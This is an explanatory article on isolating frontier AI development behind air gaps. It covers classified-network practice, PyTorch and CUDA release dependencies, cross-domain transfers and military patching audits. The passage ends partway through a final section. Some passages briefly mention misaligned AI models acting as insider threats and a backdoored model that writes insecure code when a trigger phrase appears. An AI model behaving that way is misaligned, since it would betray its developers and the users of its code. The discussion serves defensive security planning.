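# Air-gapped AI research and its dependence on open-source software and vendor support

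## What an air gap is and what frontier AI development depends on

Air-gapped AI research is the development of AI models on computers with no connection to outside networks. Governments already isolate their classified systems this way, and several recent security proposals would have the companies that build frontier models (the most capable models of their time) do the same. Isolation is awkward for these companies because they depend on outside software and support. Open-source projects publish much of the training software and revise it every few weeks or months. Chip makers supply other parts of it along with their chips, and their engineers often help customers get large clusters working. Most of the software and much of the help normally arrive over the internet.

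### Definition and near relatives

The standard US definition comes from the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), which sets security rules for the government's classified and military computers. Its glossary (CNSS, 2015) defines an air gap as an interface between two systems that have no physical connection and exchange data only when a person moves it. TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* describes the simplest case, in which someone copies files to a USB drive and carries it across. The CNSS wording, borrowed from an older internet glossary, has a loophole because a radio link can join two machines without a physical connection. The proposal that Josefowitz (2022) replied to in *Definition of "Air Gapped"* included one fix, which was to add the words "or wirelessly".

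An air gap surrounds a network, which can be very large. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft design for a laboratory that could withstand attacks by the most capable states. It describes an air-gapped network that may span several cities, with encrypted links between the sites. Machines inside the network can exchange data with one another but have no route to anything outside.

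Vendors use the term more loosely. Danielson (2025), in *What is Air Gap Security?*, counts software-enforced "logical" isolation as an air gap. IBM's *What is an air gap?* lists "logical" and "cloud" air gaps alongside the physical kind, though IBM acknowledges that the logical and cloud kinds are less secure, as well as easier to keep up to date.

Three common arrangements resemble an air gap but fall short of one. A firewalled network still has a cable to the outside. The firewall blocks traffic that its rules forbid, but a mistaken rule or a flaw in the firewall can let that traffic through. A private cloud reserves servers for one customer, but the customer's staff, and often the provider's administrators, reach those servers over a network. A one-way link uses a data diode, hardware that lets signals travel in only one direction. An inward link can bring in updates without giving secrets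 an electronic route out, and an outward link can send out logs without letting attacks in through the link. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* includes such diodes in its design for facilities that run finished models. A diode gives much stronger protection than a firewall, but it doesn't meet the CNSS definition of an air gap because the transfer isn't manual.

An air gap can also lapse. ISA's *the air gap myth and reality*, written for operators of industrial control systems, warns that temporary remote access creates a vulnerability in a network that relies on its isolation. While an engineer is connected remotely to fix a fault, even for an afternoon, the network is not air-gapped.

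### High side, low side and the US classified networks

People who work across such a boundary call the more protected network the high side and the less protected one the low side. To bring in a new version of a software library, someone downloads it on the low side, checks it for malicious code and moves it to the high side. On many government networks, the transfer goes through a cross-domain solution, an approved device or system that connects networks of different security levels and filters what passes between them. An automatic cross-domain solution does not meet the CNSS definition of an air gap either, but practitioners commonly call these networks air-gapped, meaning that they have no ordinary connection to the outside and that data crosses only by a controlled transfer.

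The US government has three main classification levels, which DW lists as confidential, secret and top secret. The Defense Department uses NIPRNet for unclassified traffic and SIPRNet, the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network, for secret information. JWICS, the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, carries top secret intelligence.

Cloud services are rated on a separate scale, the Impact Levels. Levels below 6 cover unclassified information. Impact Level 6 (IL6) is for information up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI on classified networks* (2026). Impact Level 7 (IL7) is for more tightly restricted data, and Breaking Defense (2026) calls the term "semi-official". In May 2026, the War Department, as the Defense Department now calls itself, announced agreements with eight companies to run their AI on IL6 and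 IL7 networks. Before a system is used on a government network, an official must also grant it an authority to operate (ATO), a formal decision to accept the remaining risks.

### The layers of a training system

A model consists largely of its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts in small steps. On a cluster of NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs), each step uses every layer of the system. The laboratory's training code loads a batch of text and calls a framework, usually PyTorch, which turns the description of the model into a sequence of arithmetic operations. For each operation, PyTorch calls a numerical library tuned to the chip, such as NVIDIA's cuBLAS, which multiplies matrices, or NCCL, which combines results across GPUs. These libraries rely on CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming its chips. The operating system controls the GPU through a driver, which submits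 the work to the hardware, and firmware on the GPU manages how the chip runs. At the end of the batch, the training code updates the weights.

| Layer | Examples | Usual supplier | Is the source public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | NVIDIA GPU | Chip maker | No |
| Firmware | Code on the GPU, network cards and server management chips | Makers of each component | Mostly not |
| Driver | NVIDIA GPU driver | Chip maker | In part |
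| Numerical libraries | cuBLAS, cuDNN, NCCL | Chip maker | NCCL yes; cuBLAS and cuDNN no |
| Framework | PyTorch | Open-source project with corporate contributors | Yes |
| Training code | Model design, data loading, training recipe | The laboratory, on top of open libraries | The laboratory's own part usually not |
| Cluster and monitoring tools | Linux, Kubernetes, Docker, Prometheus | Open-source projects and companies | Mostly yes |

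SemiAnalysis' *most neoclouds suck at security*, based on the research firm's tests of companies that rent out GPU clusters, gives a shorter list of essentials: the NVIDIA driver, CUDA, PyTorch, Kubernetes (which assigns jobs to machines) and Docker (which packages a program with everything it needs). It identifies the last three as open source. This matters inside an air gap because a laboratory with enough skilled people can read PyTorch, find a bug and repair its own copy, though it must then maintain that copy. It cannot do the same for firmware that it receives only in compiled form. Google is a partial exception among the large developers because it designs its own accelerators, the TPUs, and so supplies more of the stack itself.

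A laboratory may depend on obscure suppliers for fixes, including companies it has never dealt with. For example, every server has a baseboard management controller, a small chip that monitors temperature, power and memory errors and keeps working when the server is off. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, the Taiwanese company ASPEED supplies 70 per cent of these chips worldwide, and they are in every NVIDIA DGX server. An attacker who controlled one would have privileged access beneath the operating system.

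A fault in one layer can also cause errors in another. In its guidance for developers, NVIDIA describes training jobs that freeze with an error from PyTorch and NCCL, when the fault may have started with a problem moving data from the file system or across the network. A single slow GPU can also slow down a large cluster. Monitoring tools exist to catch such problems early, but interpreting their output requires knowing several companies' products well.

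### What crosses the boundary

A laboratory receives new releases, security patches and replacement parts from outside. It also receives expertise, which is harder to transfer on a disc. The AI company Imbue trained a 70-billion-parameter model with a small team. In *From bare metal to a 70B model*, it thanks NVIDIA, the server maker Dell and two other companies, Voltage Park and H5, for help in setting up the cluster, and says the team "couldn't have done it without them". An acknowledgement may be generous, but this one is consistent with work that few customers have done before and the suppliers have done many times.

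Smaller dependencies are easy to overlook. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO if we had 5 minutes to talk*, a post for laboratories' chief information security officers, suggests preparing for an air gap by recording which websites employees use, with their consent, and finding a substitute for each. Wikipedia is easy to replace because anyone can download it. Programming assistants that run on another company's servers are a larger loss. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) excludes them at the two highest of its five security levels, though a laboratory could run its own model inside the air gap.

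Attackers can also use the inbound route, which an air gap narrows but does not close. ISA cites Stuxnet, the malware that reached Iran's air-gapped nuclear facilities through compromised company devices, and ransomware that posed as an update from the equipment maker Rockwell Automation. Staff on an isolated network need real updates, so they may carry in a fake one by mistake. Thiergart and colleagues extend the concern to training data, which they would hold in a separate staging area until both software and people have checked it. They acknowledge that reliably detecting hostile content remains an unsolved research problem.

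Outbound traffic consists of error reports, logs, copies of crashed machines' memory and failed components returned to the manufacturer, any of which may contain secrets. Model weights are comparatively hard to leak this way. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that they run to terabytes, which makes them difficult to remove covertly and impossible to memorise. Training methods are easier to leak because they can fit in an ordinary log or crash report. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the group behind the SL5 draft, said in a 2025 talk that an algorithmic secret may be only a couple of lines of code.

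The two directions also depend on each other. A manufacturer that never receives the error report may be unable to reproduce the fault, and then it won't send a fix, however efficient the inbound procedure is.

How much an air gap hinders work depends on what the isolated system is for. In *Securing Intelligence*, a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026) recommend air-gapped AI for defence, research laboratories and critical infrastructure, mainly to keep sensitive queries away from cloud providers. VIDIZMO, a vendor, says in its guide *Air-Gapped AI* that most of what an organisation does with AI still works without a connection. Both positions are plausible for an organisation that uses a finished model, because its software can stay unchanged for long periods. RAND assumes fixed software in its design for isolated inference centres and acknowledges that this limits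 where the design applies. Researchers who develop new models can't keep their software fixed, because changing it is part of their work.

### The dispute over isolation

The case for an air gap starts from the value of the model weights. RAND called them the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation in the 2024 report that introduced the five security levels. IAPS puts the cost of producing them at hundreds of millions of dollars, and a thief can easily use them. Thiergart and colleagues expect a laboratory close to automating its own research to face operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. They want the laboratory's network to have no external connection as a defence against such operations.

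Critics object that isolation would slow research too much or leave it on old and vulnerable software. Thiergart (2025), speaking from within the SL5 effort in *Security*, the talk mentioned above, warned that the extreme compartmentalisation of information typical of US government programmes would bring "prohibitive productivity costs" to an industry that has to keep a competitive pace. She was describing barriers between groups of staff, though she also named air-gapping as a step that SL5 might involve. The same reasoning applies to a barrier between researchers and their tools. *America's Superintelligence Project* proposes that the government open its lists of approved software to deep-learning libraries and pay for reviews fast enough to keep up.

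Outdated software is less dangerous on an isolated network because an outside attacker has no direct path to an unpatched flaw. But an insider can still exploit the flaw, and so can a malicious file brought in with an import. Thiergart and colleagues also count misaligned AI models as insiders, which makes unpatched software a more serious risk for an AI laboratory than for an isolated power station. In May 2025, Thiergart cited the use of OpenAI's o3 to find a previously unknown vulnerability in the Linux kernel. A laboratory months behind on its patches would be running far stronger models than o3 on software with publicly known flaws.

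In 2025, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked security experts about the cost of strong security, through a workshop with 20 participants and eight interviews. Whether they stressed the need for strong security or the expense, most accepted that it was both necessary and expensive. They disagreed about whether the protection was worth the disruption for a particular organisation. The study concerned algorithmic secrets, which are harder to confine than weights. Its participants came overwhelmingly from security and only one had a background in AI research, so the group was not well qualified to estimate how much research an air gap would prevent.

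## PyTorch and CUDA: how often the training software changes

PyTorch's developers now publish a new version about every eight weeks. NVIDIA updates CUDA on a separate timetable. Each PyTorch package works only with particular versions of CUDA, which need a recent enough driver, so an isolated laboratory that wants one new feature may have to import several pieces of software together.

### Release intervals

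In January 2026, with version 2.10, the PyTorch developers announced a move from quarterly releases to one every two months (PyTorch, 2026). They have kept to that schedule since.

| PyTorch version | Release date | Days since the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 30 January 2025 | |
| 2.7 | 23 April 2025 | 83 |
| 2.8 | 6 August 2025 | 105 |
| 2.9 | 15 October 2025 | 70 |
| 2.10 | 21 January 2026 | 98 |
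| 2.11 | 23 March 2026 | 61 |
| 2.12 | 13 May 2026 | 51 |
| 2.13 | 8 July 2026 (planned date) | 56 |
| 2.14 | 2 September 2026 | 56 |
| 2.15 | 28 October 2026 | 56 |

The mean interval between PyTorch's minor releases fell from 89 days between versions 2.6 and 2.10 to 56 days between 2.10 and 2.15. PyTorch announced 2.8 on 6 August, but a PyTorch version table puts it a week earlier. This discrepancy doesn't affect the means, which depend only on the first and last dates in each range. PyTorch's outdated description on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, still gives three minor releases a year.

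PyTorch's code is changing only slightly faster than before, but the changes now arrive in smaller, more frequent releases. Version 2.10 contained 4,160 commits (recorded changes to the code), or about 42 for each day since version 2.9. PyTorch counted 2,723 in version 2.11, or about 45 a day.

The effect of more frequent releases on an isolated laboratory depends on how it reviews imports. If the work grows with the amount of changed code, smaller and more frequent batches take about the same total work. If every import needs its own approval and a full round of tests, a laboratory that takes every version now goes through the process six or seven times a year instead of four.

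A laboratory can skip versions, but PyTorch's *Release Compatibility Matrix* states that the developers publish patch releases only for the latest minor version. If the laboratory's import delay (the time between public release and installation on the high side) is more than eight weeks, it will usually install a version that no longer receives patches. With a delay of six months, it would be about three versions behind, compared with two at the 2025 pace.

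CUDA's numbered versions come out less often. NVIDIA released 12.8 on 23 January 2025, 12.9 on 1 May, 13.0 on 4 August and 13.1 on 4 December, an average of 105 days apart. Including the updates it publishes between these versions, NVIDIA lists at least eight releases from 23 January 2025 to 12 January 2026, an average of about seven weeks apart or less.

According to NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit 13.2*, the company has published critical fixes for cuBLAS, which is part of CUDA, separately from CUDA releases since 9 March 2026. The listed Linux driver also changed from version 595.58.03 in the first update to CUDA 13.2 to version 595.71.05 in the second.

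NVIDIA packages PyTorch in containers with libraries it has tested together, for customers who don't want to match versions themselves. NVIDIA's *PyTorch Release Notes* list one container for every month from January to July 2026. An isolated laboratory could import a container every few months and avoid much of the matching. It would still have to install the driver separately, because the driver runs on the host machine, outside the container.

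### How the versions constrain one another

NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit 13.2 Update 2* explains that each CUDA release requires a minimum driver version. The driver is backward compatible, according to NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit 13.2 Update 1*, so a program built for an older CUDA release keeps working when an operator installs a newer driver. An operator can therefore upgrade the driver first and the rest of the software later.

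New chips require minimum versions of all three. PyTorch's packages for CUDA 12.6 support NVIDIA's chips up to the Hopper generation, while Blackwell, the next generation, needs CUDA 12.8 or later. NVIDIA released CUDA 12.8 in January 2025. PyTorch first provided packages for it in April, with release 2.7, and the developers labelled them experimental. A laboratory that installed Blackwell chips that spring could not run them with the standard packages for PyTorch 2.6, even if those packages worked well on its older machines.

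Old chips and drivers eventually lose support. PyTorch's developers typically support the latest two minor versions of CUDA, though they have kept some for longer. They offered packages for CUDA 12.8 for about 13 months before dropping them in version 2.12. PyTorch's *Introducing CUDA 13.2 and Deprecating CUDA 12.8 (Release 2.12)* explains that the extra version added maintenance work without clearly helping users. PyTorch's *pypi torch 2.12.0* still recommended CUDA 12.6 to anyone with an older driver. PyTorch's *Notice* (2026), published in the week before 7 September, then announced that 2.14 would be the last version with packages for any CUDA 12 release, including 12.6. Version 2.15 followed about eight weeks after the notice.

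These constraints can combine in a single upgrade. Suppose a laboratory installed PyTorch 2.10 in January 2026 with Python 3.10, CUDA 12.6 and a driver of similar age, and wants to move to version 2.15 in October.

1. The laboratory reads the list of requirements in PyTorch's *torch 2.15.0* (2026). It needs Python 3.11 or later and exact versions of several NVIDIA libraries, including CUDA 13.2.2, cuDNN 9.26.0.51 and NCCL 2.30.7. Staff download them all on the low side, because the installation fails if the laboratory's mirror (its local copy of the package repository) lacks any of them.
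2. It checks the driver. One old enough to need the CUDA 12.6 packages will not run CUDA 13.2, so the laboratory imports a newer one, such as the 595.71.05 that NVIDIA lists with this release.
3. Operators install the driver on a few machines at a time, stopping the jobs there first. Because of backward compatibility, the old PyTorch should continue to run on the upgraded machines.
4. Engineers install Python, the NVIDIA libraries and PyTorch 2.15, then recompile any GPU code that the laboratory wrote itself.
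5. They compare results from the old and new installations. A program that runs without an error may still be wrong: the notes for PyTorch 2.9 warned that some custom operators could return silently incorrect results after the upgrade.

The laboratory could avoid the new driver by compiling PyTorch 2.15 for CUDA 12.6 itself. The developers still compile that combination in their automatic tests to notice if it breaks, and they estimate that a first build takes 30 to 60 minutes. But the standard build process downloads other code repositories, which the laboratory would also have to import. Few other people use this combination, so the laboratory would have to find more of the bugs on its own.

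### Counting the dependencies

PyTorch 2.15's release metadata lists 14 other packages that it directly requires. Seven are general-purpose Python packages, such as SymPy for algebra and Jinja2 for text templates, and PyTorch accepts a wide range of versions of these. Six come from NVIDIA, and PyTorch requires an exact version of five of them. The remaining package is Triton, a compiler for GPU code, which must be a version in the 3.9 series.

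A full training environment is considerably larger than this list of 14 entries. The CUDA toolkit entry alone covers ten components, including cuBLAS, so the 14 entries cover 23 separate pieces of software. That count excludes the further dependencies some of them have, as well as any software a laboratory adds to load data or run the finished model.

Moving the files is the easier part. The main PyTorch file for one version of Python on an ordinary Linux server is about 539 MB. All 28 files in the release, which cover every supported system, total 9.0 GB and fit on a cheap USB drive.

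Finding out what the files contain is harder. PyPI publishes a checksum for each file, a short code computed from its contents, so staff on the high side can confirm that their copy matches the public one. The checksum doesn't show how the publisher made the file. PyPI can also display provenance, a verifiable record of where a file came from, but PyTorch's developers uploaded the 2.15 files without it. A laboratory worried about malicious packages could instead compile PyTorch from the public source, but it would still receive cuBLAS and cuDNN from NVIDIA in compiled form.

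### Why laboratories upgrade

Each time a laboratory adopts a new generation of chips, it has little choice but to upgrade its training software. PyTorch 2.14, for example, added compiler support for Rubin, the NVIDIA generation that follows Blackwell. While it keeps the same chips, a laboratory can weigh the benefits of each new version against the work of importing it.

Release announcements stress speed more than any other benefit. Version 2.11 brought a newer implementation of attention, one of the main operations in a language model, for Hopper and Blackwell chips. PyTorch reported that version 2.12 made the eigendecomposition of many matrices at once up to 100 times faster, but ordinary language-model training seldom uses that operation, so few laboratories would notice. The loss function introduced in 2.13 is probably more useful. It cuts peak GPU memory to as little as a quarter,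 according to 파이토치 한국 사용자 모임's *PyTorch 2.13 출시 공지*, a Korean user group's copy of the announcement. Version 2.14 added a system that automatically picks the fastest available routine for multiplying matrices, which is most of the arithmetic in training.

These figures come from the developers, usually describe the best case for a single operation, and don't show how much faster a whole training run becomes. But even a small overall gain would matter on a large cluster. If an upgrade made all training 5 per cent faster and an air gap delayed the upgrade by six months, the laboratory would lose about nine days of computing on the whole cluster.

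Bug fixes are a stronger reason to upgrade when the bug affects results without causing an error. PyTorch 2.12.1 fixed several such bugs. On NVIDIA's B200, a Blackwell chip, one attention routine could give different outputs when they should have been identical. The bug was in Triton, and PyTorch's developers fixed it by moving to Triton 3.7.1. An isolated laboratory with B200s would have had to learn of the problem and then obtain both packages.

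Some repairs need no import. Weekly Project News, a newsletter that summarises activity on open-source projects, described a wrong constant in PyTorch's code for storing numbers at very low precision. The error made the steps between representable values eight times too large, which could reduce accuracy in networks with small internal values. An engineer who read the report on the low side could have corrected the constant in the laboratory's own copy. The laboratory would then have used a private fork (a modified copy of public software) until it imported a version with the official fix.

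These bugs became known because many people use PyTorch and report problems. The project encourages users who report a compiler problem to attach a detailed log in a format designed for sharing on GitHub. An isolated laboratory would have to check such a log for secrets before releasing it, or describe the problem without it.

Security fixes are another reason to update. NVIDIA scans its PyTorch containers for catalogued vulnerabilities (CVEs) and publishes the results, so a laboratory can see which known flaws a container has. The laboratory has to wait for NVIDIA to fix flaws in closed driver code.

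Upgrades also bring new faults, which is a reason to wait before installing them. One user told PyTorch's developers that preparing a model to run took several hours after an upgrade to 2.10, up from 30 minutes, according to Weekly Project News. A laboratory that waits a few weeks lets others find such problems first. Waiting longer helps less, because users report many of the serious faults soon after a release, and the laboratory misses more fixes and features the longer it waits.

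### Frozen runs and continuing research

Engineers have good reasons not to change the software during a long training run until the run ends. A new version of a GPU routine may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. The differences are tiny at first but can grow over many thousands of steps. If training then becomes unstable, engineers have to consider the new software as a possible cause, along with the data and the hardware.

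PyTorch's developers describe run-to-run determinism, where the same program performs exactly the same operations each time, as one of the features that people who train models at scale request most. Version 2.10 extended it to PyTorch's compiler and added a debugging tool that computes a fingerprint of each intermediate result. Engineers can run two versions of a model on the same input and look for the first operation where the fingerprints differ.

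The objection is therefore right about a single run. A laboratory that began a 100-day run on 13 May 2026, the day version 2.12 came out, would have finished on 21 August. It could have ignored version 2.13, which appeared during the run, with little disadvantage. But if the run used B200 chips and the faulty attention routine, engineers would have wanted the fix in 2.12.1 quickly, so even a frozen run needs a way to bring in an urgent repair.

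Most other work at the laboratory continues during those 100 days. Researchers test ideas for the next model in many smaller experiments, engineers prepare new chips for use, and other teams give existing models further training. PyTorch's developers say that more of this later training now uses reinforcement learning across many machines, which makes determinism and numerical debugging more important. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores given to its outputs. None of these groups has to keep the software that the long run started with, so an import delay directly postpones the benefit they would get from a faster routine or a bug fix.

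The delay also affects the next long run, because engineers need to test a new version on small jobs before they trust it with an expensive one. If version 2.14 reached the high side in early December, three months after its release, the laboratory could not start testing it there until then. It would either begin its next run on older software or postpone the run.

A laboratory could reduce the burden by planning its imports around its long training runs. It might bring in a complete, tested set of software two or three times a year, a few weeks before each long run, and import only urgent fixes in between. That would suit the people responsible for the long runs, but researchers who wanted a new feature would have to wait for the next import or write a version themselves.

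### Who controls the software

PyTorch belongs to a foundation under the Linux Foundation, and anyone may copy and modify it. But it relies on libraries that NVIDIA controls, and NVIDIA's decisions about them can change what PyTorch supports. In 2025 and early 2026, for example, PyTorch's packages for CUDA 12.8 still ran on Volta, an NVIDIA chip generation from 2017. Then a newer version of cuDNN, one of those libraries, dropped compatibility with Volta. To adopt that version, PyTorch's developers removed Volta support from the CUDA 12.8 packages in PyTorch 2.11, as *pypi torch 2.11.0* explains. Owners of Volta chips then had to use the CUDA 12.6 packages, and since PyTorch 2.15 removed those too, they have had to compile PyTorch themselves.

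In September 2026 NVIDIA confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face, which hosts a large share of the world's openly published models and maintains widely used libraries for running them. If the purchase is completed, an isolated laboratory that builds on open models would depend on one company for its chips, much of its training software and the site where it downloads those models.

Other chip makers are trying to make PyTorch less dependent on NVIDIA. In October 2026, PyTorch's blog introduced TorchTPU, a collaboration between Google and Meta to run PyTorch on Google's TPUs, and TorchNeuron, which does the same for Amazon's Trainium chips. If these work well, a laboratory could change accelerators without rewriting all of its research code. It would still rely on the new chip's maker for the driver and numerical libraries, and would have to arrange imports and support with that company.

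## Moving software onto a classified network

An isolated laboratory with B200 chips would have wanted PyTorch 2.12.1 quickly, because that release fixed the faulty attention routine. Its staff would have had to download the release from the public internet, decide whether to trust it, move it onto the classified network and put it where machines there could install it. Organisations with classified networks do this routinely, and the US and Australian governments have published descriptions of parts of the process.

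### Checks on the low side

An engineer downloads PyTorch 2.12.1 from PyPI, along with every package it requires, including Triton 3.7.1. The engineer then compares each file's checksum with the one on PyPI and verifies the publisher's signature if there is one.

The malware scan comes next, because a file can match its checksum and still contain malicious code. Antivirus software compares the files with patterns from known malware. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's guide to cross-domain solutions (2019) also lists detonation chambers, which run a suspect file in isolation to observe what it does. New malware can pass both tests, especially if it stays inactive until it reaches a particular kind of machine.

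Composition analysis lists the components inside a package and checks each one against a catalogue of known flaws. According to Sonatype's *An Air Gap Doesn’t Remove the Supply Chain*, intake on disconnected government networks usually omits this step. Staff check a file's type and origin and scan it for malware, but don't establish what it contains. Sonatype sells composition analysis, so it has an interest in making this claim. It also gives an example of how the analysis can mislead. Its scan of an open-source flight-control program found no violations, but a third of the components had no usable version number, so the tool could not have matched them to known flaws.

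A reviewer then approves or rejects the batch. On a US government network, the reviewer must also confirm that the new software fits the system's authority to operate. After the transfer, staff on the classified side recompute the checksums, add the files to the laboratory's mirror and test the new version on a few machines. Engineers can then install PyTorch with the same command they would use on an internet-connected computer, because the installer fetches it from the mirror.

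### Data diodes and carried media

A cross-domain solution for inbound files usually has a data diode in the middle and a server on each side. The low-side server receives the file over an ordinary network connection, in which the two ends acknowledge what they receive. No acknowledgement can return through a diode, so the server ends that connection and sends the data on by a protocol that needs no reply. Ending the connection there also protects the high side from attacks hidden in the network traffic itself. But the high-side server can't request missing data, so the sender has to add redundant data or send the file more than once.

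A data diode controls only which way data travels. It doesn't check the data, as Route Fifty's *Security compliance and collaboration* (2020) points out, so content filters on the servers do that.

In the United States, an office of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the requirements for cross-domain solutions and oversees their testing, according to the NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*. The NSA's programme for improving these solutions is called Raise the Bar. According to the vendor Owl Cyber Defense's *Cross Domain Solution FAQ*, one of the main requirements is that data to or from a high-threat network, such as the internet, must cross a one-way hardware device.

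*Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a Defense Department briefing (Adam, 2024), lists the other main rules. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53. CNSS applies the catalogue to classified and military systems and adds a supplement for cross-domain solutions. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the department's networks, sets out the steps for connecting a cross-domain solution in its *Connection Process Guide*. The device must already be on NSA's approved list. Developing a new one takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars, so Adam advises buying an existing product or modifying one.

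NSA keeps the detailed requirements on a government site that needs an official smart card, so outsiders can't check exactly what the filters must do. Raise the Bar covers systems that the US government operates or sells to foreign militaries. A private laboratory that isolated its own unclassified research could write its own rules.

The alternative is to carry the files by hand. *Birds of a Feather*, a Sandia National Laboratories presentation (Bachicha, 2022), calls this "sneakernet". Under two-person control, one employee copies the approved files to a new disc or drive while another watches, and both sign a record of what was copied. Together they take the disc or drive to the classified network, and they don't bring it back. This avoids a permanent connection, but the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that passing media between two systems effectively bridges the air gap. An attacker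 could use the media to get in if the transfers lack content filtering and detailed records.

### Why code and model files are hard to filter

Content filters work best on simple files with a predictable structure. According to Waterfall Security's *Cross Domain Solutions* (2025), they typically admit only small files, accept documents but not executable code, and reject compressed or encrypted archives. PyTorch's main file would fail all three tests because it is a large compressed archive that contains compiled code.

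A laboratory can relax the rules on size and file type, but it then has to judge the contents. For documents, the Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends taking the file apart, discarding anything that doesn't conform to the format and building a clean copy. A report remains readable if the filter changes its fonts or removes a macro, but a program may stop working if a single instruction changes, and any change invalidates its checksum and signature. The filter can confirm that a compiled file has the correct format, but a correctly formatted file can still contain malicious instructions.

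Human reviewers can't fill the gap by reading everything. A PyTorch release contains thousands of files, and according to the Australian guide, people are unreliable at finding hidden content without technical help and get worse as the material gets longer or arrives more often.

A practical substitute is a list of approved files. The low-side reviewer signs the checksum of every file that has passed, and the transfer system admits only files on the signed list. This prevents anyone from adding a file later. But the transfer system only enforces a decision made on the low side, so it will admit anything the reviewer missed. An attacker who took over the review station could approve files directly.

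Model files raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. A model with 70 billion parameters occupies about 140 GB if each parameter takes two bytes. Size is easier to deal with than the risk of embedded code, and the Air Force Research Laboratory (2021) lists support for extremely large files among the features of its X-ARBITOR transfer system. Some model formats can contain code that runs when a program loads the file, but staff can convert the model to a format such as safetensors, which stores only the numbers and their labels.

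The model's parameters themselves remain a risk. Someone could train a model to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in a request, and its file would look like any other. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) explains that a human auditor can't tell whether a neural network is safe by inspecting it, because its behaviour depends on billions of parameters set by training. A laboratory that imports an open model therefore has to test how the model behaves, and tests can miss a rare trigger.

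### How long a fix waits

Suppose that staff close a batch of imports every P days, and that reviewing, transferring and installing the batch takes L days. A fix released just before the batch closes waits L days. One released just afterwards waits for the next batch too, or P + L days in total. If fixes come out evenly over time, then:

- average import delay = P/2 + L
- longest import delay = P + L

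If software updates are batched every 30 days and each batch takes 14 days to review, a fix takes 29 days on average, and at most 44, to reach the classified network.

| Import schedule | P (days) | L (days) | Average delay (days) | Longest delay (days) | Share of fixes installed within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly, with a short review | 7 | 3 | 6.5 | 10 | 100% |
| Monthly | 30 | 14 | 29 | 44 | 53% |
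| Quarterly | 91 | 14 | 59.5 | 105 | 18% |

On the monthly schedule, a new PyTorch version would arrive, on average, about halfway through its eight weeks as the latest release.

These figures assume that each package passes its first review. A package that fails and has to wait for the next monthly batch takes 30 days longer. A hold period, in which the laboratory waits before accepting a new release, adds its full length to the delay.

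Cutting the interval between batches from 30 days to 15 shortens the average delay by 7.5 days, and cutting the review from 14 days to seven shortens it by seven. However, more frequent batches require more rounds of testing, and a faster review may miss more problems. A laboratory can get urgent fixes sooner by handling them outside the batches. Staff might be able to review, transfer and install a single package in two days, regardless of the normal schedule.

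Sonatype similarly estimates that fixing a problem takes days in a programme with disciplined weekly transfers and three months where staff treat transfers as exceptional events. It gives no measurements to support these estimates.

The list of known flaws also has to be brought across the boundary, since high-side scanners can't find a flaw they have no record of. Sonatype recommends importing signed vulnerability data on a regular schedule and checking it against a stored inventory of the installed software. A laboratory could also keep a copy of that inventory on the low side, where staff could check it against new reports every day. This would alert them to urgent problems sooner, but an intruder on the low side could learn which flaws were still unpatched.

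### What auditors found

The US Defense Department's Office of Inspector General, its independent auditor, has examined how well classified networks keep up with security fixes. *Security Controls at DoD Facilities for Protecting Ballistic Missile Defense System* (2018) compared successive scans of classified networks at five facilities and found that three had not consistently dealt with known flaws. In April 2018, critical flaws first identified in 1990, 2013 and 2016 were still open.

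NIST's catalogue lets each organisation choose its own deadlines. An official at one of the facilities said the facility allowed seven days for critical flaws and 30 for high-severity ones. If those periods began when a fix was released, the monthly schedule above would miss the seven-day deadline every time. But an import schedule can't explain why a flaw from 1990 was still open 28 years later. The auditors blamed officials for not consistently checking that security measures were working, and staff could not explain why many of the open flaws were missing from their repair plans.

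The released copy of the audit omits the number of flaws at each facility, so there is little public information on the scale of the problem. An earlier audit of missile-defence contractors, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Logical and Physical Access Controls at Missile Defense Agency Contractor Locations* (2018), does give figures. At one contractor, 483 of the 1,346 flaws found on classified workstations in June 2017, or 36 per cent, were still open in September. On the same contractor's unclassified network, 47 of 600, or 8 per cent, remained open between June and August.

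The contrast is weak evidence that staff neglect isolated machines. Most of the flaws on the classified network were minor, with 14 rated high, compared with 22 on the unclassified network. The contractor said the 14 were false alarms but gave the auditors no proof. Another contractor left 267 of 305 flaws open on its unclassified network, so slow patching is not limited to isolated systems.

Two later audits point to problems of staffing and responsibility. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Security Controls* (2020) found that the seven sites auditors visited in the military's global command-and-control system did not consistently carry out security controls, including vulnerability management. Officials at all seven thought that DISA was responsible for the system's security controls. The DoW Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Cyber Vulnerabilities Impacting Department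 of the Air Force* (2026), published under the department's new name, found that some known flaws in systems that control power, water and other infrastructure had not been addressed because all five bases auditors visited lacked staff with the expertise to fix them.

The DoW Office of Inspector General's *Lessons Learned from DoW OIG Reports on Cyber Vulnerability and Patch Management* (2026) reviews 12 reports issued since 2019, and the office has verified that department officials carried out 35 of the 41 relevant recommendations. The recurring causes in these audits were neglect, confusion about responsibility and a shortage of skilled people. A laboratory could have all three problems even with a fast cross-domain solution. The two missile-defence audits don't separate the time a fix spent in review or transfer from the time it waited to be installed, so they can't show how much of the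 delay isolation caused.

### Whether isolation makes old flaws safe

Two of the missile-defence contractors had not scanned their classified workstations for flaws. They told the auditors that scanning was unnecessary because the machines were not connected to the corporate network or the internet.

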